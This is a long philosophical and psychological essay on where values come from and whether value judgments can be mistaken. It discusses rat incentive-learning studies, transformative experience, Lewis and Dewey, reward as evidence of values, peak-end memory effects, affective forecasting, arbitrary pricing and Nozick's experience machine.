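Byrnes gives no figures, but made-up ones show how much a few steps could matter. Suppose a bodily prediction keeps 20% of its strength over each step and a prediction of value keeps 90%. At the flap, one step from the food, the bodily prediction has a strength of 0.2 and the prediction of value has a strength of 0.9. At the lever, three steps away, the strengths are 0.008 and about 0.73. The bodily prediction is 25 times as strong at the flap as at the lever, while the prediction of value is only about 1.2 times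 as strong. A full rat could then press the lever because of old memories and lose interest just before it reached the food.

Dickinson's experience with watermelon fits too, since the distant idea of it was enough to get him out of the door, but he felt nauseous only when he saw it. Byrnes gives the example of someone checking the spelling in a job application because their crush will date them only once they have a job. The hope of romance keeps them checking, but their heart doesn't race at each correction.

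Byrnes presents all this as a hypothesis, and it has some support. In 1995, Dickinson and Balleine's group looked more carefully at immediate and distant consequences, and found that incentive learning mattered only slightly for the immediate ones. The difference probably lies in how the rats had to respond, rather than in whether the reward was salt or sugar. Robinson and Berridge point out that in earlier experiments, rats newly short of salt did not work for it until they had tasted it again, even though the need and the substance were the same as in the salt study.

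Other results are harder to reconcile with this account. Robinson and Berridge also cite experiments in which rats newly short of salt pressed more on a lever that had once delivered it, and Byrnes acknowledges that rats sometimes adjust at once even when several steps are involved. In a note added in January 2026, he says that he oversimplified. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would presumably have felt his stomach turn at the thought of another one, so at least in people, some bodily predictions seem to occur even when no food is at hand.

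### Values that come from neither feeling nor reasoning

The woman who put a value on health by averaging her days of flu and food poisoning used past feelings to predict future ones. If the rats had done this with their fifty sprays of salt at −4, they would have predicted another −4 and wrongly avoided the lever. They also couldn't have worked out that the lever was worth approaching unless they had learned from experience that salt tastes better when the body is short of it.

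Innate wiring therefore seems to be a source of value in its own right. The rats had to learn that the lever predicted salt, but not what salt would be worth to them that day. It makes sense that this response evolved to depend as little as possible on trial and error, because a shortage of salt can kill. The conditioning that Pollock relies on can't explain this alone, because the salt lever acquired its negative value by conditioning and then lost it without further conditioning.

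This counts against the simplest form of the claim that people and animals acquire their values through episodes of feeling. It doesn't show that the rats felt nothing when they approached the lever. Near the end of the lever's appearance, most of them licked their lips or paws, as rats do when they taste something sweet, so perhaps the lever already seemed good to them. If so, the feeling was new and came from the way their brains are wired, not from anything they had felt about salt before.

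Byrnes mentions a way past feeling might explain the result. The rats had probably been very slightly short of salt now and then, and some of their food must have tasted slightly salty, so they might have generalised from a faint preference to a strong one. Rats do generalise in this way with very dilute sugar water. They seek it when thirsty without any special experience, perhaps because it tastes to them like the plain water they have always drunk. Byrnes thinks generalisation is the less likely explanation of the salt study, and fifty disgusting sprays should have affected the rats more than a few faintly salty pellets.

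People may have innate responses of this kind to more than food and drink. Byrnes thinks curiosity and friendship depend on them as much as thirst does. Someone lying in bed may realise that a colleague admires her and feel good at once, although nothing has happened in the room. Byrnes thinks parts of the brain that have learned to recognise admiration send predictions to the innate circuits, so those circuits don't have to recognise it themselves. It is hard to see how genes could build a circuit that recognises admiration. He admits that he doesn't yet know how most of these social responses work.

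### Choices that nobody can try out first

Unlike rats, people can ask others about things they haven't experienced. A thirsty traveller who has never tried coconut water can learn from a stallholder that it is refreshing. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices, being told by others isn't enough.

Paul starts from how we ordinarily choose. We imagine what each option would be like, give it a value, and weight that value by how likely it is. Someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling tropical fruit, can't do this, because they don't know what it tastes like and can't work it out from other fruit. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if having it is the only way to learn what it is like, and *personally transformative* if it also changes what a person cares about most.

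Paul thinks that having a first child is usually both. A woman deciding whether to become a mother may have good estimates of the probabilities, such as the chance of a healthy baby or of sleepless nights, but she doesn't have a value to multiply them by. Years of looking after nieces won't give her one, because on Paul's view the attachment to one's own child is unlike anything that came before. Paul may be right that past feelings are a poor guide if innate wiring responds to a newborn as the rats' wiring responded to salt.

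Elizabeth Harman, another philosopher, replies in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) that a woman can still decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what other people tell her about the value of being a parent. She can learn how good something is without learning what it is like. Similarly, most people who have never had a kidney stone know they don't want one because they have heard about it from people who have.

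People can use testimony to estimate the value of something they have never experienced. Suppose a woman has never tried durian, but ten people who generally share her tastes have. Seven liked it, at +4, and three hated it, at −6. She should expect 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = +1, so it is just worth a try. This estimate may well be more accurate than imagining how durian would make her feel, since people often misjudge how even familiar things will make them feel.

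Paul doubts that testimony can do the same for parenthood. A woman can't learn from other people's satisfaction what her own life as a parent would be like, and if she set aside her own view to follow the averages, the choice would hardly be hers. That last point seems weak, because someone who follows good advice about durian is still making her own choice.

 

The change in what she cares about is a harder problem. Suppose she now values a life without children at +5 and a life with children at +2, but having a child would change these values to +1 and +8. Whichever she chose, she would afterwards think she had chosen well. Parents can truthfully tell her that they are glad of their choice, and so can people who stayed childless. She can learn from them how each life looks to those living it, but not which set of values to use when she chooses. Paul suggests she instead ask whether she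 wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become.

### Mill's experienced judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argues that some pleasures are better than others in kind as well as in amount. To compare two pleasures, he relies on the preferences of people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, he considers it more desirable. If they would also put up with more discontent to have it, and wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other, he considers it higher in quality.

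Mill thinks that judges who have experienced both higher and lower pleasures prefer those that use their higher faculties. A fool or a pig might disagree, but only because "they only know their own side of the question". Where the judges disagree, he accepts the majority's verdict. Everyone else has to take the judges' word for it, so Mill in effect gives a rule about whose testimony to trust.

An obvious difficulty is that many people who have read poetry would rather have a drink. Mill replies that some of them choose badly out of weakness, as people do when they damage their health for pleasure while knowing that health is the greater good. Others have lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasure, an ability he compares to a tender plant that dies easily if neglected. Both things happen, but unless we can tell independently that a judge has lost the ability, we could use this reply to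 dismiss anyone who prefers the lower pleasure.

Experiments on incentive learning suggest that an individual must also have experienced something in a particular state, such as hunger or fullness, to know its value in that state. Balleine's rats had eaten plenty of pellets, but those that had eaten them only when hungry still overvalued them when full. Similarly, a man who has only read novels at midnight after a long shift doesn't know what reading is worth to him when he is rested.

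Parenthood is a hard case for both Mill's test and Harman's reply. Parents have lived both with and without children, so they seem to be ideal judges, but their memories of childless life are shaped by the concerns that parenthood gave them. No one can be a parent first and then experience life as someone who has never had children.

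## Can a constructed value judgment be mistaken?

Harman trusts what parents say about parenthood, and Mill trusts people who have tried both poetry and drink. But testimony about value is worth trusting only if value judgments can be right or wrong. C. I. Lewis thought most of them can. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), he argued that people can test "aspirin is good for headaches" much as they test "aspirin dissolves in water".

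### What Lewis thought experience could correct

Lewis made an exception for felt value. He counted felt goodness and badness as part of the *given*, the part of an experience that we couldn't conceivably be mistaken about. When a woman feels her head hurting, she isn't claiming anything about what caused the pain or how she will feel in an hour, so nothing that happens later can prove her wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, Lewis didn't call this awareness knowledge, because it can't be in error. What she says about her headache can still be false, because she can lie about having one.

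Lewis sorted statements about value into three kinds, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* sets out:

1. *Expressive statements* convey a value that someone is feeling now, such as "This hurts". They make no prediction, so there is nothing to test.
2. *Terminating judgments* predict that an action will lead to a particular felt value, such as "If I take this tablet, my head will feel better within the hour". She can settle the matter by taking the tablet.
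3. *Non-terminating judgments* attribute value to an object or a situation, such as "Aspirin is good for headaches". They imply predictions about other days, other headaches and other people. She can grow more confident with each success, but she can never finish testing.

Lewis could treat judgments about objects as predictions because he identified an object's value with its potential to give people good experiences. He denied that any object is valuable for its own sake, so he would have rejected Kagan's suggestion about Lincoln's pen. He did allow that an object may give someone a good experience just by being in front of her, and he called this *inherent* value.

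On this account, an action can fail in two ways. The aspirin may not relieve the woman's headache, in which case she got a probability wrong in the earlier calculation. Or it may relieve the headache and let her go to a party that turns out to be dull, in which case she got the value of an outcome wrong. Only the second mistake is about value in the narrow sense, though either could make her regret taking the aspirin.

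Lewis argued that the given must be certain because every probability is relative to some evidence, and if that evidence were itself only probable, the reasoning could never start. Nelson Goodman replied that the evidence only has to be credible to some degree on its own. This partial credibility seems enough for value judgments too. A woman who can't tell whether a faint sensation in her tooth is painful or merely odd still has some evidence that the tooth needs attention.

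W. V. Quine, another of Lewis's students, raised two further difficulties. One was that we test beliefs against experience in groups. If the woman's head still hurts after an aspirin, she can conclude that aspirin doesn't work, that the tablet was too old, or that this was the wrong kind of headache. She can infer from her disappointment that she was wrong about something, but not what. The same is true of almost any belief about the world, so this gives no special reason to doubt beliefs about value.

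Quine's other objection is specific to value. If several pieces of copper conduct electricity, the next piece probably will too, but what pleases people varies from person to person and from day to day. He therefore doubted that past pleasures support predictions about future ones. Lewis thought this would imply that nobody ever has good reason to expect to improve his own life or anyone else's, which he considered absurd. Almost everyone who burns a hand hates it, but a song that delights one listener may irritate another, and may irritate the first listener too by the tenth hearing. Judgments about burns are therefore much easier to test than judgments about songs.

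### Dewey and the four o'clock coffee

Dewey also thought that people can test value judgments, and he saw no difference in method between appraising something and reaching a conclusion in chemistry. Welchman (2010) explains in *Dewey's moral philosophy* that Dewey thought value judgments can be true or false in a pragmatic sense, though he did not believe there are special moral facts for them to describe.

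John Dewey distinguished *valuing* something (prizing or enjoying it) from *evaluating* it (working out whether it is worth prizing). In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) he wrote that "the fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability".

Suppose a woman enjoys a coffee every afternoon at four. She has no reason to question this until she starts sleeping badly. Dewey thought people evaluate things only when there is some trouble, such as a lack or a conflict. She then looks into the conditions of her enjoyment (does she like the coffee, or getting away from her desk?) and its consequences (is the coffee keeping her awake?). She tries decaffeinated coffee for a week, enjoys the break as much as before and sleeps better. She now wants decaffeinated coffee at four, and this desire is based on facts she hadn't considered when she wanted regular coffee.

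Lewis would say that every cup was good while she drank it, and that she has learned something about the effects of coffee. Dewey was reluctant to call the first enjoyment a value. He wrote that without thought, enjoyments are only "problematic goods", and that they become values once intelligent behaviour has changed them.

Lewis and Dewey also disagreed about the purpose of testing value judgments. Lewis had a final standard, the quality of a life "found good in the living of it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey gave up the search for an ultimate end and looked instead for a method of improving value judgments. Lewis also thought experience could tell people what is good but could never settle by itself what is right or just, a distinction Dewey did not make.

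Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, objects that Dewey never made clear how enjoying leads to evaluating. In some passages people move from one to the other without noticing, and in others they begin evaluating only when a difficulty jolts them into it. Dewey also left unsettled whether the two differ in kind or in degree. If they differ in kind, he has to explain how a conclusion reached by thought can be about the original enjoyment. If they differ only in degree, his theory risks reducing all value to immediate feeling or to thought. In 1949 Dewey wrote in a footnote that the difference is one of degree, and admitted that some of his earlier writings had gone too far towards separating them.

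Eames tries to repair the theory with ideas from elsewhere in Dewey's work. One continuous organism both feels and thinks, and every feeling has causes and effects that the organism can trace. The coffee drinker can investigate her enjoyment because it is connected with caffeine, her desk and her sleep.

This explains how thinking can affect a feeling, but not how much the feeling counts once the thinking is over. Suppose she had found that coffee had nothing to do with her bad nights. She would go back to it, and if anyone asked what was good about it, she could only say that she enjoyed it. The inquiry would have removed a doubt about the coffee without adding to its value. In that case Lewis's description seems better, because the enjoyment was good all along.

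### Disgust as evidence about oneself

Lewis and Dewey both describe the woman as testing a judgment about coffee. In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, proposed that she is also learning about her own values. They noted that someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I hated it" seems to be admitting a false belief about himself. They asked what evidence could correct such a belief, since facts about how the world is don't by themselves establish how it ought to be. They answered that the brain treats *reward*, its internal signal of how things are going, as evidence about what the person values. De Font-Reaulx makes a very similar proposal, that reward is evidence of basic value.

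Their example is escamoles, a Mexican delicacy. A man tries them for the first time and enjoys them, so he thinks they are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Next he hears that they are very healthy. He feels nothing at this news, but he already values health, so his opinion of the dish goes up again. Finally, he remembers that he recoils from any insect near his mouth, and decides that his disgust is poor evidence of whether he really dislikes the dish. He raises his opinion once more, though the larvae may still disgust him.

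The last step uses a pattern of reasoning called *explaining away*. Lorell illustrates it with a wet pavement. Either rain or a sprinkler could have made it wet, so the water makes both more likely. If you then learn the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely again, because the sprinkler already explains the water.

We can assign illustrative probabilities to the possible causes of the man's disgust. Before he feels disgusted, he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he really dislikes escamoles and, independently, a 0.1 chance that he has an inborn aversion to eating insects. Either would certainly produce disgust. If neither is true, there is still a 0.05 chance that he will feel disgusted for some other reason, such as a bad smell in the restaurant.

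The chance that he has neither is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the chance that he has at least one is 0.37. The overall probability of disgust is therefore

P(disgust) = 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.05 = 0.4015

Since a real dislike always produces disgust, Bayes' rule gives

P(dislike | disgust) = 0.3 / 0.4015 ≈ 0.75

Feeling disgusted has made him much more confident that he dislikes escamoles. Now he learns that he has the inborn aversion. The aversion would have made him feel disgusted whether or not he disliked the dish, so his disgust is no evidence that he dislikes it, and the probability of dislike goes back to 0.3. If he had learned that he didn't have the aversion, the probability would have risen to about 0.90.

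The probability returns all the way to 0.3 only if the aversion always produces disgust. If it did so only 80% of the time in people who had no other reason to dislike the dish, his disgust would still be some evidence, and the probability would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.35.

The calculation also assumes that an inborn aversion isn't one of his values. Lorell makes the same assumption about a sadist who feels good when he hurts people but doesn't want to hurt them. If the sadist is sure that he was born with this response, his pleasure is weaker evidence that he values other people's pain. Most people would want him to reason this way. But on Lewis's view, the cause of a feeling would make no difference to how it feels. If the next mouthful of larvae will disgust the man as much as the last, that counts against eating it, whatever caused the disgust.

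He may therefore need two estimates. The first is how unpleasant the next mouthful will be, and learning about the aversion shouldn't lower it, because the aversion isn't going away. The second is whether he has anything against escamoles apart from the aversion, which matters if he thinks he could get used to them or is deciding whether to serve them to friends.

### Is there anything to be right about?

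One reader objected that a person who tries something and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, not about himself. Before a person tastes escamoles, there is no fact about whether he likes them. If he values something at 20 but not at 40, his values have changed, as wine changes when it matures.

Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, has an example that supports their view better than the escamoles do. A woman believes she values power, even at some cost to other people. When she gets the chance to step on a colleague, she feels much more squeamish than she expected, and on reflection she thinks she would have felt the same at any time in her life. She already knew what power was and what getting it would do to the colleague, but she was wrong about how much she would mind. The objection is stronger for the escamoles example, because the main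 thing the man didn't know was how they taste.

Wentworth and Lorell accept that values can also change. They count the long-term effects of pregnancy and ageing on what people find rewarding as changes in values, not as discoveries.

In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes argues that there may be no fact for people's beliefs about their values to approach, although saying that people learn about their values suggests that there is. Reflection can change the standards by which someone goes on reflecting. For example, a man who comes to admire people who trust their instincts will treat his next doubt differently from a man who comes to admire caution. The two could begin with the same desires and end up with very different values because of which thought occurred to them first. Byrnes contrasts this with mathematics, where the axioms fix what anyone can prove from them, whatever order they work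 in. He also thinks that reflection could go in circles.

Wentworth and Lorell replied that their main claim was about how people think. The brain reasons *as if* there were values to discover, and it could do so even if there were none. They compared this to a program that assumes it is inside a simple computer game, when its only input comes from a webcam. The program would try to locate game objects that didn't exist.

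The follow-up makes the bolder suggestion that a person's values are real to the extent that supposing a consistent set of values is the most compact way to describe his rewards. It compares this to a screen that shows a computer-generated object from many angles. The object does not exist, but a viewer who supposes that it does can predict that a scratch on its side will still be there when it turns round. The follow-up acknowledges that the suggestion could turn out to be false, because someone's rewards might not fit any consistent pattern.

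This gives "real values" a fairly clear meaning, but it makes them a matter of degree and sometimes of choice. The rats that avoided a salt lever until they were short of salt might have changed their values, or they might have valued a steady level of salt in the body all along. The second description is more compact, so it is better by this standard. The same standard would also count many changes of mind as no change in values, if someone could find a general enough description.

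People face a similar choice when they decide which rewards to trust. Wentworth and Lorell say that someone who feels a rush from a drug concludes that the drug is interfering with the signal, just as a viewer would blame the screen if half of it went blue. But some people say they love the drug. One reader described someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when she is ill. She could say that illness distorts her feelings, or that she values singing only when she is well, and no further experience would decide between the two.

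Wentworth answered that good theories often leave something undetermined. In a simple model of a gas, someone could know the speed of every particle and still be slightly unsure of the temperature, so two people with different starting assumptions might give slightly different answers. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because the disagreement about temperature becomes negligible with enough particles. Two people who disagree about whether a drug reveals or distorts what someone values might disagree just as much after another hundred doses.

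### Cold water and colonoscopies

Experiments on memory can detect some errors without first establishing what anyone's real values are. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 men put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water was at 14°C and the hand stayed in for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the men did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so for most of them. The men then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

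The long trial contained all the discomfort of the short trial, plus another half-minute of it. The researchers explained the choice by suggesting that people remember an episode mainly by its worst and last moments, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Later writers call these the *peak-end rule* and *duration neglect*. Suppose a man's discomfort is 8 out of 10 throughout the first minute and falls steadily to 6 during the extra half-minute. The average of peak and end is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so he remembers the long trial as milder. But his total discomfort, measured as intensity multiplied by seconds, is 8 × 60 = 480 for the short trial and 480 + 7 × 30 = 690 for the long one.

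In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found much the same pattern. They asked 154 people having a colonoscopy to rate their pain every minute, and afterwards to judge their total pain. These judgments depended strongly on the worst pain and on the pain in the last three minutes. Patients didn't remember long procedures as especially bad, although procedures ranged from a few minutes to more than an hour.

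Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) followed this with a randomised trial of 682 patients, reported in *Memories of Colonoscopy*. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients rated the pain of their final moments at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others, and the whole experience at 4.4, compared with 4.9. They were also somewhat more likely to come back for another colonoscopy in the following years. The effect on memory was reliable but small, at half a point.

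A later meta-analysis, *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* (Alaybek et al., 2022), supports part of this picture. It found a correlation of about 0.58 between people's overall judgments of an episode and the average of its peak and end, while duration had little effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted those judgments about as well, so the studies are better evidence that people neglect duration than that they rely specifically on the peak and end.

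The rule also seems to work less well for longer and more varied experiences. Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) had students report their happiness every day during a week's holiday. The peak and the end didn't predict especially well how happy the students later remembered being, and their happiness on the most memorable or unusual day predicted it better. Tully and Meyvis's *Questioning the End Effect* (2016) reports a series of experiments in which endings had no special weight.

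### Predicting how things will feel

People also misjudge feelings they haven't had yet. Psychologists call predictions of such feelings *affective forecasts*. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference. Among former colleagues who had been through it, reported happiness differed much less, and those who had recently got tenure weren't reliably happier than those who had been refused it.

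This comparison involves different people at different times, so the two groups of professors might have differed in other ways. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) followed the same people over time, at a university that assigned students to halls by lottery. The students expected their hall to affect their happiness a great deal, but a year later those in the good halls were about as happy as those in the bad ones.

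In a more serious example, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave handheld computers to 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 similar healthy people, who used them to report how they felt at intervals for a week. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were in a worse mood, although healthy people predicted that dialysis would make them much less happy. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference, but not one as large as the healthy people expected.

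If health matters only because of how people feel, healthy people seem to overestimate how much kidney failure would harm them. But the study tests only a prediction about mood. Someone can accept its result and still prefer to be healthy because they value health partly for itself, as Frankena did, or because they don't want to spend several days a week attached to a machine.

Some psychologists think people's errors in forecasting their feelings are smaller than they look. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, pointed out that researchers often ask people how they will feel *about* an event, and later ask how they feel in general. A student may be right that a bad exam result will upset her whenever she thinks of it, and still report that she is fairly happy in general. Levine and colleagues found that people overestimated their reactions less, or not at all,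 when the two questions matched. Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied that many studies with matching questions still show the bias.

People are better at predicting how their feelings will compare with other people's than these studies might suggest. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Mathieu and Gosling found that people who predicted stronger feelings than others tended to have stronger feelings, though the correlation was modest. A woman could therefore be wrong about how miserable a bad result would make her but still be right that she would mind it more than her friend would.

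### The price of an unpleasant sound

Unlike a forecast, which can be compared with the feeling it predicts, a price may have nothing so definite to match. In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) played students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 30 seconds of a harsh, high-pitched sound through headphones. They asked some students whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. All the students then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing the sound again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, knowing that their answers could determine what they had to listen to and how much they earned.

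Students who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60. Both groups asked for more when the sound would last longer. Their prices were consistent with one another, but the overall level depended on a number the experimenters had chosen. Inexperience doesn't explain this, because the students had just heard the sound. They knew it was unpleasant and that a minute of it would be worse than ten seconds, but they couldn't tell from the unpleasantness how much money to ask for.

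Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment and found a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. But a meta-analysis of 53 studies by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found a moderate effect of arbitrary numbers on the prices people name. The influence is probably real, but the 20-cent gap in the original experiment may overstate it.

Psychologists had by then been arguing for some time that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for one, and that the way of asking affects the result. The classic evidence concerns pairs of bets like these:

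| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose the safer of two bets when they can have only one, yet put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested 173 students on pairs of bets like these, and 127 of them put a higher price on the other bet every time they chose the safer one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless methods had caused this result, but they found the same reversals when they ran a similar experiment with real money in 1979.

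Here a person can discover a mistake without knowing how either bet would make her feel. If she values the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5, she should prefer the long shot, but she has just turned it down. At least one of her answers has to change, though she can't tell which from the inconsistency alone. The students who priced the unpleasant sound also show that someone can give consistent answers after starting from an arbitrary number.

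### Should memory or the moment decide?

Kahneman later described the conflict in the cold-water experiment as one between an experiencing self, which lives through each moment, and a remembering self, which evaluates the experience afterwards and makes the decisions. If the two disagree, we have to decide which one to believe.

The pain happened whether or not the man remembers it, which is a reason to judge the trials by their moments rather than by his memory. But the long trial's total of 690 units of discomfort is also a constructed judgment. He feels each moment as it comes and never feels the total, which depends on treating a discomfort of 8 as twice as bad as 4 and every second as equally important. Lewis criticised Bentham for adding up values in this way. He thought the value of hearing a symphony depends on how its movements fit together, so it differs from the sum of their values.

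We can still argue against choosing the long trial without adding up the pain. The men went through the same minute of cold in both trials, and the long trial added 30 more unpleasant seconds. Someone who wants less pain has no reason to choose those extra seconds, however he measures pain.

A defender of memory could reply that the longer trial has a better shape, as a story does when things improve at the end. Lewis's standard of a good life gives this some support. He thought nobody could be certain of the value of a whole life, because it is never all present at once and people must judge it from memory and imagination. Carter (1975), in *C. I. Lewis and the immediacy of intrinsic value*, concludes that a life "found good in the living of it" must look good to the person looking back over it, and that an experience may later acquire a value it didn't have at the time. For example, a miserable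 year of training may come to seem worthwhile after a runner finishes her first marathon.

But the runner hasn't forgotten how long the year was. She knows what she went through and thinks the result was worth it. If the men in the experiment chose the long trial because they had lost track of the extra half-minute, they weren't judging its shape with the facts in mind. One way to find out would be to show each man a second-by-second record of his discomfort and let him choose again. If he still wanted the longer trial because he liked the way it ended, we couldn't use the record to refute his preference. If he switched, he would be admitting a mistake. Dewey would probably have approved of this method, since the man examines what his preference depends on before he acts on it.

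The colonoscopy patients have a further reason to welcome a gentler ending. A patient who remembers the procedure as tolerable is more likely to return for the next one, when a doctor may find a tumour early enough to remove it. That chance could easily be worth a few extra minutes of mild discomfort. The benefit comes from what the memory leads her to do, so she could accept the longer procedure even knowing that it involves more discomfort than the shorter one.

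## Do all values come from pleasure and pain?

Constantin leaves this question open. The answer may depend on whether the question is about how people acquire their values, what moves them to act, or what is worth wanting for its own sake.

### How money becomes part of happiness

Mill thinks that people desire only happiness, by which he means pleasure and the absence of pain. But some people seem to want money or virtue for its own sake. In *Utilitarianism* he explains this by association. A boy wants coins because they buy sweets. After years of associating money with enjoyment, he may want to own money more than anything it could buy. Mill says that money is then no longer a means to his happiness but part of it. He thinks people come to love virtue in the same way, first because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and later for its own sake.

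This is a plausible history of values, and it shows how a constructed judgment can start out instrumental and become intrinsic. But if happiness is just pleasure, it is harder to see how money can be *part* of it, since a bank balance isn't a pleasure. Mill may mean that the miser enjoys the thought of being rich, but then money is still a means to that enjoyment. Or he may mean that being rich is one of the things the miser's happiness consists of, but then happiness includes more than pleasure. Mill says things that support each reading.

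### Norms that people believe before they feel them

Learning by association takes time, but children pick up the rules of their group quickly. Carruthers, in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, proposes a faster way to learn them. A child first comes to believe that the group requires or forbids something. The belief then makes the act feel good or bad, much as expecting a wine to be good makes it taste better. Other people's approval and disapproval can strengthen the feeling later.

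Carruthers thinks this ability evolved because our ancestors lived in tribes of around 1,000 adults who shared most of their tastes and rules. People who broke the rules risked ridicule, exile or violence. Those who obeyed the rules only out of calculation would have broken them more often, and others would probably have noticed their motives.

In one experiment Carruthers cites, children heard statements such as "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad" about groups they had never met, and they formed matching attitudes. Pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things didn't have this effect. In another, a short story gave people an attitude to an unfamiliar group that survived many rounds of conditioning in the opposite direction. Both experiments are about groups of people. For rules, Carruthers relies mainly on how early and reliably children begin to follow them and to protest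 when others don't. He calls his explanation a reasonable hypothesis.

If he is right, some values start as beliefs and become attached to feelings later. A boy who has learned that nobody eats before his grandmother may feel uneasy the first time a cousin does, although nobody has ever punished him over it. A hedonist could reply that the boy trusts his parents because they have fed and comforted him, which may be true, but he didn't learn to value this rule by finding that it led to pleasure. Rats newly short of salt also valued salt without having learned from experience that it would be pleasant. So the historical claim is probably true of many values and false of some.

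### Does pleasure drive every choice?

Carruthers's work gives more support to the claim about motivation. *Pleasure and Desire* argues that a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. When a woman imagines going for a swim or visiting her aunt, her pleasure or displeasure becomes part of how each option seems to her, so she can compare two things that otherwise have little in common. Carruthers thinks nearly all decisions involve valence in this way, and that intuitive choices always do.

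This claim could easily become impossible to test. If someone visits a depressed friend out of duty and dreads every minute, Carruthers can say that letting the friend down would have felt worse. To test that explanation, he needs evidence of the feeling besides the choice itself, such as brain activity or the effects of a drug that dulls feelings.

In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav goes further and proposes that feeling is the only form of value that drives action. In *Hedonism, egoism, and human motivational architecture*, Sripada (2013) uses a model with two motivational systems to challenge the idea that people who seem altruistic are always after pleasure or some other benefit to themselves. Both positions could be true, though they sound opposed, because Shenhav's claim is about what pushes people to act and Sripada's is about what they are trying to achieve.

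Carruthers relies on the same difference. According to the publisher's summary of Carruthers (2023), *Human Motives*, people would be hedonists if pleasure were an intrinsically good property of experience. On his account, pleasure represents *its object* as good. When the woman imagines her friend recovering, her pleasure makes the recovery seem good to her, and she wants the recovery itself. Carruthers therefore accepts that valence is central to choice while leaving room for genuine altruism and acting from duty.

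### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick devised a thought experiment to show that people want more than pleasant experiences. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a machine can give you any experiences you want for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or being loved. Once inside, you won't remember plugging in. Everyone else can use a machine too, so you needn't stay outside to help them. If people cared only about how their lives felt, they should plug in.

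Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tested his original version, in which people plug in for two years at a time, and found that 66 of 79 students preferred reality. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as worrying that the machine might not work.

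Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were simply attached to the life they had. He asked students to imagine learning that they were *already* in a machine, and whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports his results:

| What students learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |

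The prison result is weak evidence of how much people value reality, because anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison, and it comes from only 24 students. The other two results are a bigger problem for Nozick, since about half of the students stayed in the machine with no prison to avoid. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that people may refuse to plug in because they are biased towards the present state of things and dislike risk.

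Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. 55% thought Boris should choose the machine. But in two earlier surveys, 60% chose the machine for Boris when he had already spent half his life in one, and 48% did when he hadn't. So attachment to one's present life may account for about 12 percentage points, far less than the gap of almost 40 points between Boris's case and Nozick's. The rest presumably comes from other changes to the story, including choosing for someone else.

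If people refuse the machine out of bias, their refusal is poor evidence that reality is worth wanting. This helps a hedonist defend the claim that only pleasure is worth wanting, but not the claim that people aim only at pleasure, because people who refuse are still choosing their present lives over more pleasure.

Boris's life in the machine was also much more enjoyable than his real life, so people who chose it for him might still have thought that reality mattered somewhat. Rowland (2017) therefore made the two lives equally happy in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, and 73 of 81 people said that Boris should choose the real one. People could not answer that the choice made no difference, which is a serious flaw according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no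 difference. Most said that reality mattered in itself.

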